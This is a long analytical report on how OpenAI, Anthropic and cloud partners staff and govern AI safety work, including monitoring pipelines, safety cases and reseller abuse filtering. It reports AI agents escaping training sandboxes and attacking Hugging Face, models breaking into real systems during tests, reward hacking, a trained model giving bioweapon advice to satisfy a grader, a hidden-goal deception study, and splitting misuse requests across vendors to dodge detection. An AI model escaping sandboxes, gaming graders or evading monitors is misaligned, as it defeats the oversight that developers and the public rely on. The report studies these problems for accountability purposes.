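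OpenAI could provide better evidence by reporting how many members of Superalignment and Mission Alignment still spent most of their time on safety a year after their teams closed, and how much computing power their projects used before and after. If five of Mission Alignment's seven people now worked on ChatGPT's sales features, for example, the safety work would have shrunk, whatever the company called it. OpenAI could also report whether the projects continued, since a researcher can stay in safety and still have to drop a long-term question to work on a launch. The company is preparing to sell shares to the public, and a breakdown of staff by function in its offering documents would be more reliable than a spokesperson's statement, because investors can sue over false statements in those documents.

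### New rules for training

OpenAI slowed its research considerably after the July attack. It stopped many models from running code in its research systems and paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on models meant for release. It kept its largest run on hold until 28 August. After another escape on 20 September, it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It later held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

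These delays are better evidence of authority than an organisation chart, because OpenAI lost time against its rivals with each one. But they came after public embarrassment, and a company may be less willing to wait without public scrutiny.

The new monitoring works in stages:

1. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity for every piece of text it produces.
2. If they find something suspicious, larger automated systems examine the model's reasoning and actions.
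3. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious cases it pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. If those teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

At the last step, the run stops unless somebody can show that nothing is wrong, whereas normally a safety researcher would have to persuade a project leader that something was. OpenAI has also built a control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of the order and doesn't rely on each project to build its own off switch. The whole sequence should take about an hour at most.

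When OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack through the new system, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face. This was an easy test because the developers knew what they were looking for. The September escape was a better test because it was a live incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that the system flagged the escape within 15 minutes and that a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later.

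Monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as running the models it watches. This happens to match the percentage OpenAI promised Superalignment, but it is a share of a different total. If the monitored work took a third of all OpenAI's computing, monitoring would take less than 7% of the total. OpenAI would find this computing harder to withhold, because the new rules don't let it continue a run without monitoring, whereas it could refuse a research team's request for chips without stopping anything else.

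### Safety cases

On 28 September OpenAI went further with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would become safety cases, which are organised arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use them.

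As a hypothetical example, OpenAI might argue in a safety case for a training run that the model can't harm anyone outside the company. It could claim that the sandbox has no route to the internet, citing as evidence that a recent version of the model spent days looking for one and failed. It could also claim that the monitors would detect an escape, because they caught 98 of 100 staged attempts. A reviewer could then challenge each claim separately, for example by noting that the model will be more capable at the end of the run than the version that tried to escape. OpenAI does recommend testing the barriers with partly trained models.

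Its other suggestions include removing training tasks that reward cheating, keeping records that nobody can alter, and pausing runs automatically. Developers should also measure how often a model realises it is being tested, and set a level at which they stop, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Automated graders shouldn't see the model's written reasoning. If they rewarded reasoning that looked harmless, the model could learn to write it while still cheating, and the monitors would lose one of their best sources of information.

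The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, but it moved quickly to use safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, lists them among the processes the company has introduced. OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before release to customers.

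### Who can say no

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023 and revised in April 2025, lets the company's leaders accept or reject safeguards recommended by the Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior employees. Safety staff therefore have an advisory role, as they do at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but OpenAI also has a board committee outside management that oversees the leaders' decisions. In September 2024, OpenAI gave this committee the authority to delay releases.

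The changes since the summer have given employees more power to interrupt a run than to decide what happens next. Under the November document, the advisory group "may" review decisions about a model but doesn't have to. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the group in 2025, left the company in July. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists her departure among several by senior safety staff.

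Formal authority also does little good if employees are afraid to use it. At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the outside investigation of the July attack. He says managers told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but he believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

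In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information, that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that it was about to sign contracts with outside safety assessors. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. Either way, the firings could lead colleagues to talk to METR less, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure which conversations are allowed.

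David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned shortly afterwards. Jain held the title of head of safety at OpenAI, though Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* gives it to Robinson.

### Building around the models

OpenAI's lack of older departments did have advantages. Its safety staff had no separate search or email business to protect, and the people who trained the models could change them in response to a failure. Within about seven weeks of the July attack, OpenAI had turned it into a test of whether models would break into the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its normal safeguards switched off, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. The same structure let OpenAI adapt its internal monitoring for customers, so the system can stop a customer's agent that seems to be exceeding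 its permissions.

A big technology company's AI division could do the same for its own models. But OpenAI could halt most of its frontier training without asking the managers of unrelated products. Because it controlled the whole system, its classifiers could also use a model's internal activity, a signal that older moderation tools built for videos or posts don't have.

OpenAI built most of these functions after it needed them. It sold access to its models before Willner arrived, and ChatGPT had been in use for more than a year before the company published a threat report. It extended monitoring to all tool-using training and tests of its strongest models only after some of them had attacked another company. Rapid hiring filled many gaps, but several people who knew why OpenAI had designed its safety process as it did, including Heidecke, Agarwal and Robinson, had left by the end of October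 2026.

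## How Anthropic built its safeguards, security and policy teams

Anthropic employed safety researchers for about two years before it released a product that the public could misuse. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. It had about 40 people in April 2022 and released its chatbot, Claude, in March 2023, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*. Anthropic had more time to prepare than OpenAI, which had sold access to GPT-3 before it had a head of trust and safety. But Anthropic then grew so fast that, by its own account, its defences and its checks on training were falling behind by the spring of 2026.

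Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* put Anthropic at 85 people at the start of 2023 and 300 later that year. The company had about 2,300 at the end of 2025, according to Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026), and 5,300 nine months later, 62 times its size at the start of 2023. A safety team that doubled every year over that period would have grown only 13-fold, and its share of the company would have fallen by nearly four-fifths.

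### Which teams came first

Anthropic has done alignment research and policy work since its founding. Its president, Daniela Amodei, had been OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy and before that a risk manager at Stripe, according to Observer. Another founder, Jack Clark, had run OpenAI's policy work.

Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes an Anthropic alignment meeting that a reporter attended in 2023. Evan Hubinger, a researcher, was planning to train a version of Claude with the secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible, to see whether ordinary safety training would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who led the meeting, warned him not to assume the training would fail. Research like this needs a model and some computing power but no customers, so Anthropic could start it early.

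Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tests models for dangerous capabilities. It grew out of work that the company described in July 2023, and by then Anthropic had spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts. Fortune reported in September 2025 that the team had about 15 people and was part of the policy department. Google's staff objected to a similar arrangement in 2026, but Anthropic's evaluators had never belonged to a separate model-building division, and Anthropic was a far smaller company than Google.

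Anthropic turned to security next, hiring Jason Clinton from Google in 2023 as chief information security officer. Vitaly Gudanets took over the post in 2025. The Safeguards team writes detection rules and runs what Anthropic calls policy vulnerability testing, in which outside experts try to get the model to break the usage policy on subjects they know well. Compliance staff obtain certificates from outside auditors, including one for ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems.

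| Function | Earliest dated evidence | Published size |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Founding, 2021 | About 40 FTEs in 2025, including interpretability (McAleese's guess) |
| Policy | Founding, 2021 | None |
| Frontier Red Team | July 2023 | About 15 people in 2025 (Fortune) |
| Security | Security chief hired in 2023 | None |
| Safeguards | Classifiers against biological weapons, May 2025 | None |
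| Compliance | Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 | None |

The dates for Safeguards and compliance mark the first major results, so people must have started working on both earlier. Google, Microsoft and Amazon probably have their largest advantage in the functions that have no published size.

### How the Responsible Scaling Policy created jobs

Early versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy barred Anthropic from releasing a model that had crossed a threshold until the required protections were in place. Managers therefore had a commercial reason to hire safety staff, because without protections built in advance, Anthropic would have had a finished model it couldn't sell.

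Some versions of the policy also called for particular teams. In October 2024, Anthropic promised to set up an executive risk council and an in-house security team, and to search its offices for hidden listening devices. It had built both teams by the following spring, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. Clinton had been in his post for more than a year by October 2024, so the security team probably added to the staff he already had.

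The policy's largest known demand for staff came in May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model would give serious help with biological weapons, so it switched on a stricter set of protections as a precaution. They required several kinds of lasting work:

- Classifiers had to check conversations in real time. Staff have to train them, retrain them as users find new tricks, and decide which biologists should be exempt.
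- Monitoring staff had to look for people getting round the classifiers, pay outsiders who reported weaknesses, and fix those weaknesses quickly.
- Security engineers had to put in place more than 100 controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold the model weights.

Anthropic didn't announce how many people this took. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the new classifiers did not cover conversations between the models and Anthropic's contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. Contractors are probably less dangerous than anonymous customers, because Anthropic can identify them. A team with enough time to check every route to the models would probably have found such a large gap sooner, though the cause may have been an oversight that more staff would also have missed.

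A company can also avoid hiring by relaxing its security requirements. About a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The change may have been sensible, since such people are very hard to stop, but it reduced what the security team had to achieve before the release.

In version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported. The new version also added regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic says many of these goals will take work by people in many departments across the company.

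The new version gives managers a weaker commercial reason to hire, because missing a roadmap goal doesn't stop a release. But it makes shortages easier to see. The gap in the contractor conversations became public because Anthropic disclosed it in its August 2026 risk report.

### The 150 engineers moved in 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced on 31 August that the company had temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The effort began in early April, before Anthropic knew that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests, and most teams had finished by early summer. Anthropic disclosed the break-ins a month before the announcement, and some coverage treated the move as a response to them. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, for example, used the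 present tense, reporting that Anthropic "is seconding" the engineers.

The security team led the effort and could override other work, including research. Researchers left pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features, and each team had to meet strict criteria before its members could return to their previous work. The effort included removing standing access to systems containing model weights, blocking outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default, and retiring old shared services.

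If Anthropic grew steadily in 2026, it had about 3,000 employees in early April, so the 150 engineers were about 5% of the company. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) reports personnel costs of $1.711 billion in the third quarter, or about $108,000 per employee per month. At that rate, the engineers cost $48 million over three months, a minor expense equal to about 0.4% of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue. The larger cost was whatever the delayed features would have earned.

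The move shows how quickly a standalone lab can change its priorities. Anthropic had few unrelated products to keep running, and the security team could get help from product engineers without negotiating with another division. These engineers were also reasonably well suited to the work, because the person who wrote a program can tell whether it still uses an old shared service more easily than a security specialist who has never seen it.

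It is also evidence that Anthropic had too few people in these functions. Anthropic explained that its exposure to attacks was "growing faster than our defenses". Glass.ai's count of 119 safety staff in March was surely too low, but Anthropic had fallen well behind if a month later it needed to move 150 engineers and stop most feature development.

Anthropic's checks on its reinforcement learning tasks, called environments, had a similar problem. Automated monitors flag suspicious environments, but a person has to decide whether each one is faulty. By the spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them.

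The backlog in a review queue like this can grow quickly. If the company makes 1,000 environments a month, the monitors flag 10% of them, and the reviewers can handle 90, the backlog grows by 10 a month. If production doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, it grows by 110 a month.

Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month in April and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as rewarding cheating or being impossible to solve. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, a mistake that overworked people are especially likely to make.

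An experiment suggests how much this checking matters. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty environments and tested it in simulations. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated companies and, to satisfy an automated grader, gave advice on making bioweapons. In the hacking simulations, Anthropic's public models did nothing as severe. Because every environment was faulty, the experiment exaggerates the danger, but it supports counting the people who check training tasks as safety staff.

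Anthropic wrote that the April effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms, where it generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, pointed out that Anthropic didn't notice the earliest break-in, in April, for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It has since built a classifier that blocks escape attempts during tests and alerts a person.

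The evidence that Anthropic was understaffed is stronger than the evidence that it was flexible, because most of the former comes from Anthropic's own admissions. A large company might already have had the security engineers, although existing departments don't prevent this kind of scramble. Microsoft, with far more security staff, also had to redirect the equivalent of 34,000 engineers after hackers got into its systems. Anthropic at least began before any break-in became public. In February it had also acted early, discarding three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after noticing signs of cheating.

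### Staff and safety spending in the prospectus

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share sale on 26 October 2026. The sale raised $81.3 billion, and the shares began trading on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The prospectus appears to add little about safety staff, since published accounts of it don't break down employees by function.

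Anthropic also did not disclose how much it spends on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, which drew on Reuters' reading of a draft. It warned investors that this research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers, and that the returns are unclear. Money is probably the least scarce of these, because Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

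Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November, with third-quarter results and details of how it uses Claude internally. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that employees use it to automate evaluations and safety audits, among many other tasks. Since April, Anthropic's monthly use of Claude, valued at customer prices, has exceeded its monthly personnel costs, excluding stock. Even so, the backlog of environments built up where a person had to decide, so automation hasn't removed the need for reviewers.

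The prospectus also revealed that Anthropic had delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) was unimpressed by its treatment of safety. He thought Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company and was playing down both the danger and its willingness to bear real costs to reduce it. If he is right, the prospectus could understate how much safety work Anthropic does, since investors may not want to hear about expensive precautions.

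Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic's governance adds much protection. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors and receives the company's risk reports. He considers the trust a good governance body but not a safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The trust would matter most if safety staff wanted to delay a model and managers refused, but no such case is publicly known.

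### The second reassignment

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would have to direct its talent towards checking its systems "even more so than it has already", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Eleven days later, he announced that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

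If technical employees still make up 56% of the workforce, 100 people are about 3% of the technical staff. That is a smaller share than in April, but these people came from the teams that make Claude more capable, so their absence should slow the next model more directly. The reports give no date for their return.

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of that model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for the weights than it had, and that no incident had prompted the delay. This may be the delay Anthropic disclosed in October, though neither document makes that clear. Amodei said the delay would last longer if progress was unsatisfactory by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of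 its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down by itself, and this delay is evidence against that view. Investors don't seem to have minded the delay, since the shares rose 15.9% that day, though other news may have helped.

The safety teams may need the extra people just to keep up with the models. METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a team that had six months to study a given amount of progress in 2025 would now have about three months.

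### Criticism from outside and from former staff

More staff would help only if staff can solve the remaining problems. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to believe operational excellence and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. He grants that safeguards handle most problems with today's systems, but he thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low.

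Anthropic has conceded that its audits before release didn't show that its models had problems as serious as those the break-ins revealed, and it calls the subject "unsettled science". A hundred engineers can close thousands of security holes, and Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000, but they can't run a test for hidden misbehaviour if the test hasn't been invented.

In October 2026, Olson complained in *Anthropic has bigger problems than Claude's feelings* that the company's interest in whether Claude can suffer was diverting attention from cybersecurity. This criticism is weaker because Anthropic moved far more people to security that year than could plausibly be working on Claude's welfare, and a rule against cruelty to a chatbot needs little engineering.

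The best-known criticism from a departing employee came from Mrinank Sharma, who led the Safeguards Research Team and resigned in February 2026. He wrote in a public letter that the world was "in peril" and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was, at Anthropic as elsewhere, to let values govern actions. Anthropic thanked him for his work and pointed out that he had not been head of safety or in charge of its safeguards as a whole. This was accurate but didn't address his complaint. The letter was too general to show whether his team lacked people, computing power or influence.

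The small number of such critics is weak evidence that employees are satisfied, because until 2024 some of Anthropic's severance agreements barred departing staff from disparaging the company. Co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in July 2024 and said that Anthropic would not enforce those terms against anyone raising safety concerns.

Current employees can use an emergency alert system, an internal forum, or an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic promises confidentiality and protection from retaliation, but it doesn't appear to have published how many reports it receives or how often they have changed a decision.

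## Who does the safety work when a large company invests in a lab

Microsoft, Amazon and Google all own shares in standalone labs, rent computers to them, sell their models and build competing models. Some of the large companies' safety staff work on the labs' models, mostly because their employer sells those models to its own customers. Owning shares seems to lead to little additional safety work.

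### Four roles in one company

Each role brings different safety work and a different kind of power over the lab's model:

| Role | Safety work that usually comes with it | Power over the lab's model |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholder | None | Votes and board seats, if the shares carry them |
| Computing supplier | Securing the data centres | Can refuse more capacity, within its contracts |
| Reseller | Filtering requests, looking for abuse, suspending customers | Can refuse to sell the model, or limit who gets it |
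| Rival developer | Testing its own models | None |

In August 2025, Microsoft used its power as a reseller to limit Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, to selected customers. Its red team had reported "ugly" safety findings, according to *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025), which drew on reporting by The Verge. A reseller can restrict a model this way whether or not it owns part of the lab. But Microsoft had moved much faster earlier that year with R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because its chief executive, Satya Nadella, sped up the testing and launch. A reseller may be less strict when it badly wants the model.

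A reseller that also develops rival models has people who know how to test a frontier model, which should make it better at reselling one. But it also has a commercial reason to favour its own products, a risk Anthropic describes in its prospectus, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. A lab may therefore be reluctant to show such a partner how its models work.

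### The joint Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a more ambitious arrangement, a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft says the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021. Any model above the capability thresholds they agreed on needed a review before its first release or before either company put it into a product. The reviewers tried to find out what the model could do and whether it was safe.

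On paper, neither Microsoft nor OpenAI could launch a powerful OpenAI model without the approval of their joint board (OpenAI, 2023). Neither company seems to have published the board's membership or voting rules, so it is unclear whether Microsoft's members could have blocked a launch that OpenAI wanted.

The board dealt only with deployment, not with decisions about what to train. It would probably have had no say over the internal test from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026.

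### The test of GPT-4 in India

According to OpenAI, GPT-4 was the first model that needed the joint safety board's approval. Microsoft apparently let members of the public use it before the board had approved it. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (2024) raised the case in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They wrote that Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India in 2022 as part of a new version of its search engine, Bing. They refer to "OpenAI's safety board", by which they seem to mean the joint board.

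The story took almost two years to come out:

1. In November 2022 a user in India complained about disturbing replies from the Bing chatbot, as Fortune (2023) later reported.
2. In February 2023, after the chatbot had told a New York Times columnist that it loved him, Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, based on "earlier models".
3. In June 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told The New York Times that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recorded at the time.
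4. By 8 August 2024, when Warren and Trahan sent their letter, Microsoft had reversed its denial.

Microsoft's 2023 statement may have been accurate, since a test that began with older models in 2020 could have included GPT-4 two years later. The June 2024 denial is harder to excuse. A spokesperson who didn't know which users had which model may have made an honest mistake, but that would mean Microsoft kept poor records of who was testing what.

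A limited test on members of the public can upset or mislead them just as a full launch can, so a pre-release review that leaves out such tests has a large gap. Microsoft's defenders could argue that a limited test is not a release, but that depends on how the two companies defined the word, and they don't appear to have published a definition. A better defence is that nobody had used the process on a real model before, and people make mistakes with new procedures. The board later reviewed GPT-4, and OpenAI said it had learned valuable lessons from doing so.

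OpenAI also informally warned Microsoft to go slowly in adding OpenAI's technology to Bing, according to IANS's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, which relayed a 2023 report. Microsoft launched the Bing chatbot anyway.

### The agreements of 2025 and 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their partnership in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that it would hold about 27% of OpenAI, worth roughly $135 billion, and that its rights to OpenAI's models would last until 2032. Those rights now covered models built after OpenAI reaches AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The announcement didn't define the guardrails or assign anyone to judge them.

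An independent panel of experts must now verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. The panel's decision mainly affects money and intellectual property rather than safety. For example, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end when the panel confirms AGI or in 2030, whichever comes first.

Until then, the research rights also cover models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use. It is unclear from the published terms whether Microsoft could sell a model that OpenAI had decided was too dangerous to release. The old joint board would have had to approve such a launch, so it matters whether the board still exists.

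In April 2026 the companies revised the agreement again. Microsoft kept its licence but lost its exclusivity, and OpenAI gained the right to sell all its products through any cloud provider (Microsoft, 2026). The motive was at least partly commercial. According to the news site Index.vn, OpenAI's chief revenue officer had complained in a memo that month that the partnership limited OpenAI's reach among business customers.

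Neither announcement mentions the joint board, and neither company appears to have said that the board has closed. In its November 2026 account of its safety reviews, OpenAI named its own advisory group and board committee, not the joint board. The joint board has probably ended or lost most of its importance. It made more sense when Microsoft was the only large cloud provider selling OpenAI's models. The board would now let Microsoft help decide when Amazon, a competitor, could start selling one.

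### Amazon and Google as Anthropic's shareholders

Amazon expected to own 14.7% of Anthropic after its share sale, and Google 13.7%, all in non-voting stock, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* had earlier reported a 12% cap on Amazon's stake. The two reports may count the shares differently.

Amazon has no seat or observer on Anthropic's board, so it has no right to listen when the directors discuss whether to delay a model. According to Anthropic's prospectus, Amazon's shares would generally become voting shares if it sold them to an unrelated buyer. The buyer still couldn't outvote the founders, whose company holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, or replace the directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

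No published term appears to give Amazon or Google the right to inspect or test an unreleased Claude model, or to veto its release. Their commercial contracts could include such rights, and a reseller would presumably want to try a model before selling it. But the public conditions concern computing. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing, in $5 billion installments, as Anthropic reaches certain levels of computing capacity. Nobody has reported that any installment depends on an outside safety evaluation.

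This arrangement keeps Amazon and Google, which compete with Anthropic, from interfering in its decisions, but it also leaves two of the best-staffed companies in the world unable to stop Anthropic if it neglects safety. The loss is probably small, because both companies earn a fee whenever a customer uses Claude through their platforms and might well have used their votes to ask for faster releases.

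Amazon now has much the same roles at OpenAI. It has committed up to $50 billion, according to Index.vn, and the April agreement lets it sell OpenAI's products. It doesn't seem to have disclosed any safety rights that come with the investment.

### One request through a cloud platform

When a customer buys directly from OpenAI, the lab's own teams do all the safeguards work and pass what they learn to colleagues who work on the models, as OpenAI (2025) described.

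A cloud platform divides these jobs. Suppose a criminal opens an Azure account in the name of a small software firm and asks an OpenAI model to help malware escape detection. Under the terms that Microsoft published in 2025, the request would go through these steps:

1. Microsoft's filter checks the request, mainly for hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm and attempts to trick the model. Malware doesn't fit any of these well, so the request may pass.
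2. The model may refuse, because OpenAI trained it to.
3. If the model answers, Microsoft's filter checks the answer too.
4. Microsoft can store the exchange for up to 30 days and have employees read it if software flags it. Some approved customers can opt out of this.
5. If the employees find abuse, Microsoft can contact the customer and suspend the account.

Microsoft promised customers that OpenAI would not see their requests or the answers. OpenAI would therefore learn about a criminal among those customers only if Microsoft told it. The companies sometimes cooperate this way, as they did in their joint investigation of state-linked hackers in early 2024.

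Amazon's platform, Bedrock, gave both companies less information for detecting abuse. Under its 2025 terms, Amazon ran Claude in accounts that Anthropic couldn't access. Amazon didn't store customers' requests by default, and it checked for abuse with software instead of human reviewers. It could share anonymous statistics with Anthropic, which might show, for example, that requests for malware had doubled, but not who was making them.

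| Task | Bought from the lab | OpenAI's model on Azure | Claude on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | The lab | Microsoft's filter and OpenAI's refusal training | Anthropic's refusal training, and an Amazon filter if the customer adds one |
| Keeping logs | The lab | Microsoft, for up to 30 days | The customer, if it chooses to |
| Suspending the customer | The lab | Microsoft | Amazon |
| Learning of misuse first | The lab | Microsoft | Amazon |

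The two cloud columns describe the 2025 terms, which the companies may have changed since, especially for their most capable models. Data retention has become a problem for Claude Fable, released in 2026. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic discusses the problem in its prospectus. *Microsoft Restricts Internal Claude Fable Access Over Data Retention Fears* (2026), from the newsletter Spanda AI Brief, reports that Microsoft restricted its own employees' use of the model because of "data retention risk". A lab that keeps more conversations can find more misuse, but it may lose customers with confidential information.

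The division of work affects a large part of Anthropic's business. Hindustan Times reported that cloud platforms brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. That is about $7.8 billion of $16.29 billion. The cloud provider also bills these customers, so Anthropic may not even have a payment card to match against a banned account.

Labs don't have to accept this. When Microsoft began to offer Claude in November 2025, Anthropic ran the model on its own systems, and Microsoft mostly handled access and billing. Anthropic could therefore see much more of what those customers did.

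Even the cloud provider may not know who is using the model. If a homework app with 200,000 students uses Claude through Bedrock, for example, Amazon sees one customer, the app's developer. If a student repeatedly asks how to make a poison, only the developer can tell which student it is. Amazon could suspend the app, but that would cut off all the other students too.

### Two filters and the gaps between them

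A second filter can help a great deal with subjects that both companies cover. Suppose a model answers 5% of requests for self-harm instructions, and the cloud provider's filter misses 10% of such requests. If the mistakes are unrelated, only 0.5% get through. In practice, a request disguised well enough to get past the model will often get past the filter too. If the filter misses half of the requests that the model answers, 2.5% get through, half as many as without the filter.

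The overlap is less useful for severe risks. In 2025, Microsoft's standard filter had no separate category for hacking or biology, so protection in those areas depended mostly on the model's own training. A lab may have better classifiers for these subjects, but they protect cloud customers only if the cloud provider runs them too.

People can also hide misuse by splitting their requests among the companies that sell a model. A group could break a hacking project into nine harmless-looking requests and send three each to OpenAI, Azure and Amazon. An investigator who saw all nine might recognise the plan, but each company would see only three. The group could already do something similar by using Claude and ChatGPT directly, but resellers make the problem worse because even the company that built the model can't see all the requests made to it.

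The companies also have different financial incentives to be strict with customers. In 2025, Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of every dollar that customers spent on Claude through their platforms, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Suspending a customer who spends $1 million a year would cost the cloud provider about $160,000 in fees and Anthropic about $840,000. The cloud provider might also lose that customer's other business. On Azure, Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of what it earns from reselling OpenAI's products, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). Suspending a similar customer there would cost Microsoft the full $1 million in sales, though it would save the cost of running the model. OpenAI could be strict about Azure's customers without directly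 losing money, but it has no way to suspend them.

On this evidence, a partner adds a second check when its own staff can test the model and refuse to sell it, as Microsoft's did with Grok 4. The joint board covered both companies' launches, so it should have been a stronger check, but it failed to stop Microsoft's test in India. No serious attack is publicly known to have succeeded because a lab and a cloud provider each left the safety work to the other, but such a case would be hard to discover because neither company would have the full record.

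### Which staff belong in which count

Microsoft's count of more than 400 responsible AI staff at the end of 2023 probably included people who had helped review GPT-4. Their work made OpenAI's model safer. Crediting Microsoft with all of these staff and OpenAI with the joint review would probably count some of them twice.

The same problem arises with staff who watch for abuse on a cloud platform. Suppose Microsoft has 30 people reviewing flagged conversations on Azure, and 60% of their work concerns OpenAI's models (both numbers are invented). The equivalent of 18 full-time staff would then belong in Microsoft's total when comparing how many safety staff each company employs, but in OpenAI's when comparing how much protection each company's models get. In the second comparison, only the other 12 could count towards Microsoft's own models and everyone else's.

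These people may also know less about the model than the lab's staff do. According to IANS, only a few teams at Microsoft could see the code and weights of OpenAI's models in 2023, and some Microsoft researchers complained about this. Safety staff outside those teams would have had to test the models much as a customer would, or rely on OpenAI's results.

Both companies probably leave other people out of their counts. An employee who passes reports of misuse from Amazon to Anthropic might have a job title in sales or partnerships. Contractors who review conversations may not appear in either company's staff total. The developer of the homework app works for neither company, but only she could find the student asking about poison.

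## What standalone labs depend on cloud providers for

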